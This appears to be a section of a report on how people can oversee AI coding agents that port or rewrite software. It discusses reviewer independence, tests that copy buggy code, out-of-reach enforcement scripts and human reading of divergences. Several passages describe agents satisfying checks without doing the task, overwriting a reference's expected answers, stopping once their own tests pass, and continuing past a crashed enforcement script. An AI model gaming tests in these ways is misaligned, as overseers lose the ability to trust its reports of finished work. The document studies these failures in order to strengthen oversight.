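The two models missed partly different errors, but they still missed more of the same errors than chance would predict. It also isn't clear that the benefit came from using different models, because GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. On the 29 items for which Song had complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and a mixed pair found 82, a gap small enough to be luck.

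Reviewing in a new session made little difference by itself. On a score that combines errors found with false alarms, Claude got 28.6% when it reviewed its work in a new session and 27.1% when it did so in the session where it had written the work. The records of Claude's reviews are less reliable than the others because Song kept no raw output from them. Even so, separate contexts like those of Bun's reviewers probably give an overseer less independence than they seem to.

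### Tests that copy the code

The GNU library's `atoi` returns 42 for "4294967338". If an agent's port returns 2,147,483,647 instead, a model that reads the port to write a test for this input will probably expect that value, and the port will pass. The port will fail if the model writes the test from the GNU function, because the test will then expect 42. Both tests record what code does, but the first is circular because it checks the port against its own behavior.

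A model writing a test has to supply an expected result. The code is often the most detailed evidence it has, and nothing in the code marks which lines are mistakes. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) measured how buggy code affects the tests models write, using 318 Java methods with real bugs. Eleven models wrote tests from the buggy version of each method and, separately, from the fixed version. The researchers then ran every test on both versions.

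| What the model saw | Tests that expect the bug | Tests that catch the bug |
|---|---|---|
| The buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| The fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| A description of the method, written by a model from the buggy code | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| The buggy code and the description | 3.80% | 3.17% |

The percentages are low because most tests never trigger the bug and so pass on both versions. In a rewrite, the fixed code corresponds to the reference and the buggy code to a faulty port. On these figures, tests written from the reference would catch nearly three times as many faults as tests written from the port. Models that wrote the best tests from fixed code also tended to write the most misleading ones from buggy code, so using a stronger model doesn't solve the problem. A description helped only if the model could no longer see the code.

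*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) found the same pattern in programs written by models. Tests that a model wrote after producing faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the task description alone detected 25%. Giving the model both the description and the code was barely better than giving it the code alone, and asking it to reason step by step didn't help.

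Konstantinou and colleagues counted a fault as triggered if a test made the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, and as detected only if the test also expected the right answer. Tests written from the description alone often triggered fewer faults than the others but detected more, because their expected answers were better. When a reference supplies the answers, a harness detects every fault that a test triggers. An agent can therefore read its own port to look for inputs likely to trigger faults, as long as it doesn't also decide the expected outputs. Liang and colleagues add that it matters who may revise a test later, since an agent with that permission can replace the reference's answer with its own.

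Expected results can also come from requirements written in business language. Ma and Eisty (2026) found in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* that expected results generated this way agreed more with the requirements than with the program under test. In a rewrite, such tests could expose inherited defects, but they would also flag old behaviour that customers rely on.

Agents tend to stop once their own tests pass, which is weak evidence that the work is finished. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop features in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's tests passing also passed the hidden tests. Among comparable groups of attempts, 52.9% were correct when the agent's own tests passed and 47.9% were correct when they failed, so the agents' test results were a very weak indicator of correctness. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that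 revises code and tests together. Most of the system's failures were programs that passed the generated tests but failed the project's own held-out tests.

Generated tests can still be valuable. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that they caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, compared with 17.2% for tests that people had already written. The comparison favours the models because they received relevant context for the task, while the human tests were general-purpose. Still, it suggests that an overseer with only a thin, old test suite should let a model add to it and take the expected answers from the reference.

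### Keeping the check out of the model's hands

Agents sometimes satisfy a check without doing the task, so there is good reason to put the check where the agent can't influence it. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) describes a tool that attempts this for web applications. The tool records the original application's exact inputs and outputs before an agent starts to rebuild it. Small scripts then monitor the agent's actions and are supposed to block any that break the rules, such as the rule to build one tested piece at a time.

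The report's title calls the specifications "mechanically enforced", a claim that Fawcett withdrew in October 2026. The script for one central rule had crashed every time it ran, and the agent had carried on. The blocked actions in the evaluation came from a separate script in the test set-up, and that script also had gaps. A team can avoid this by deliberately breaking each rule once to see whether the tool catches it, as it would plant a bug to test a harness.

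Following the process didn't guarantee a good result. In one pair of runs, the agent that followed it failed a held-out test, while the agent that ignored it passed every test. One pair can't show how often this happens. In another comparison, a model given only the source and one instruction did as well as the tool on a small application and better on a larger one.

Scripts that only allow or block an action can't damage the code. Fawcett contrasts them with systems in which a model makes corrections, citing *AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026). In that paper's system, one agent extracts business rules from old code, a second turns the rules into a specification, a third writes a new program, and a fourth tests it and requests corrections. In a scenario about billing disputes, the new program passed 75.8% of an independent set of eleven tests (about eight) with the correction step switched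 off and 12.1% (about one) with it on.

The scenario was small, at 195 lines, and the model was GPT-4o-mini, which is now old. In three other scenarios, the correction step raised the score from zero to 25%, 44% and 53%. The average over all eight scenarios was almost the same with and without the correction step. Ahmed and Galib recommend keeping the best version so far instead of the latest one. Their testing agent worked from the specification that the other agents had written and never compared the new program with the old one, so it could request a change that made the new program less like the original.

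Feedback from outside the agent works better. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code left by the last. The agents completed 51% of the chains without feedback, and 59% when the researchers told them only that a request had failed and allowed one repair per failure. But the repairs also increased the share of chains in which something that had worked later broke. In a separate experiment, models repaired between a tenth and a third of their failures when told only that something was wrong, and between a quarter and a half when told which test had failed. A harness with a reference program can also report the input that caused the failure and both programs' outputs.

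### What passing tests leave for a person

In Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project*, a developer describes using AI agents to replace the engines that run the small scripting languages of SkyWalking, a system for monitoring other software. The work took about five weeks and changed some 77,000 lines. The agents' code sometimes passed every specification test even though its internal logic was wrong and it either didn't fit the rest of the system or couldn't be extended.

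As the main safeguard, the developer ran more than 1,290 expressions through both the old and new engines and required identical results. This comparison can't catch unmaintainable code that gives the right answers, so the developer also read how the agents had solved each problem. A second model reviewed the tests and found expected values that matched the new code's mistakes, the same fault that Zhao and colleagues measured.

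The developer had also decided which parts of the old and new engines had to match before any agent wrote code. The internals could change completely, but every user-visible setting, metric name and piece of script syntax had to stay the same, because hundreds of installations had dashboards and alerts that relied on them. An agent can list everything a program exposes, but the source code doesn't show which parts customers have built on. During the work, the developer regularly stopped agents that were improvising around a conflict with the plan, changed the plan and started again.

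Once the harness is running, someone has to read the divergences. Ahmed and Galib describe a telecom company's program that lost a fifteen-year-old exemption for suspended accounts when it was translated. One of their test scenarios has a similar rule, under which suspended customers can only place orders to disconnect. The old program accepts such an order, and a port without the exemption rejects it. To an outsider, either result could be the bug. Someone who knows the business would see that suspended customers still need a way to leave, and would have the port corrected.

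Models can help prepare these decisions. Ahmed and Galib's system found 92% of the business rules that an expert had listed, and 90% of the rules it produced were on the expert's list. A person can mark which rules on such a list the company still wants, but won't see the rules that are missing from it. In a scenario about escalating faults, the system missed three of thirteen rules, which were inside nested conditions. If the port lacks those rules too, comparing it with the old program on inputs that trigger them can reveal the omission.

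An overseer can't read every rule this way when the program is large. The system extracted 115 rules from eight scenarios totaling about 2,000 lines, or one for every 17 lines. At that rate, a program of half a million lines would have nearly 29,000 rules. The overseer would do better to start with the rules on which the old and new programs disagree and those where a mistake would do the most harm.
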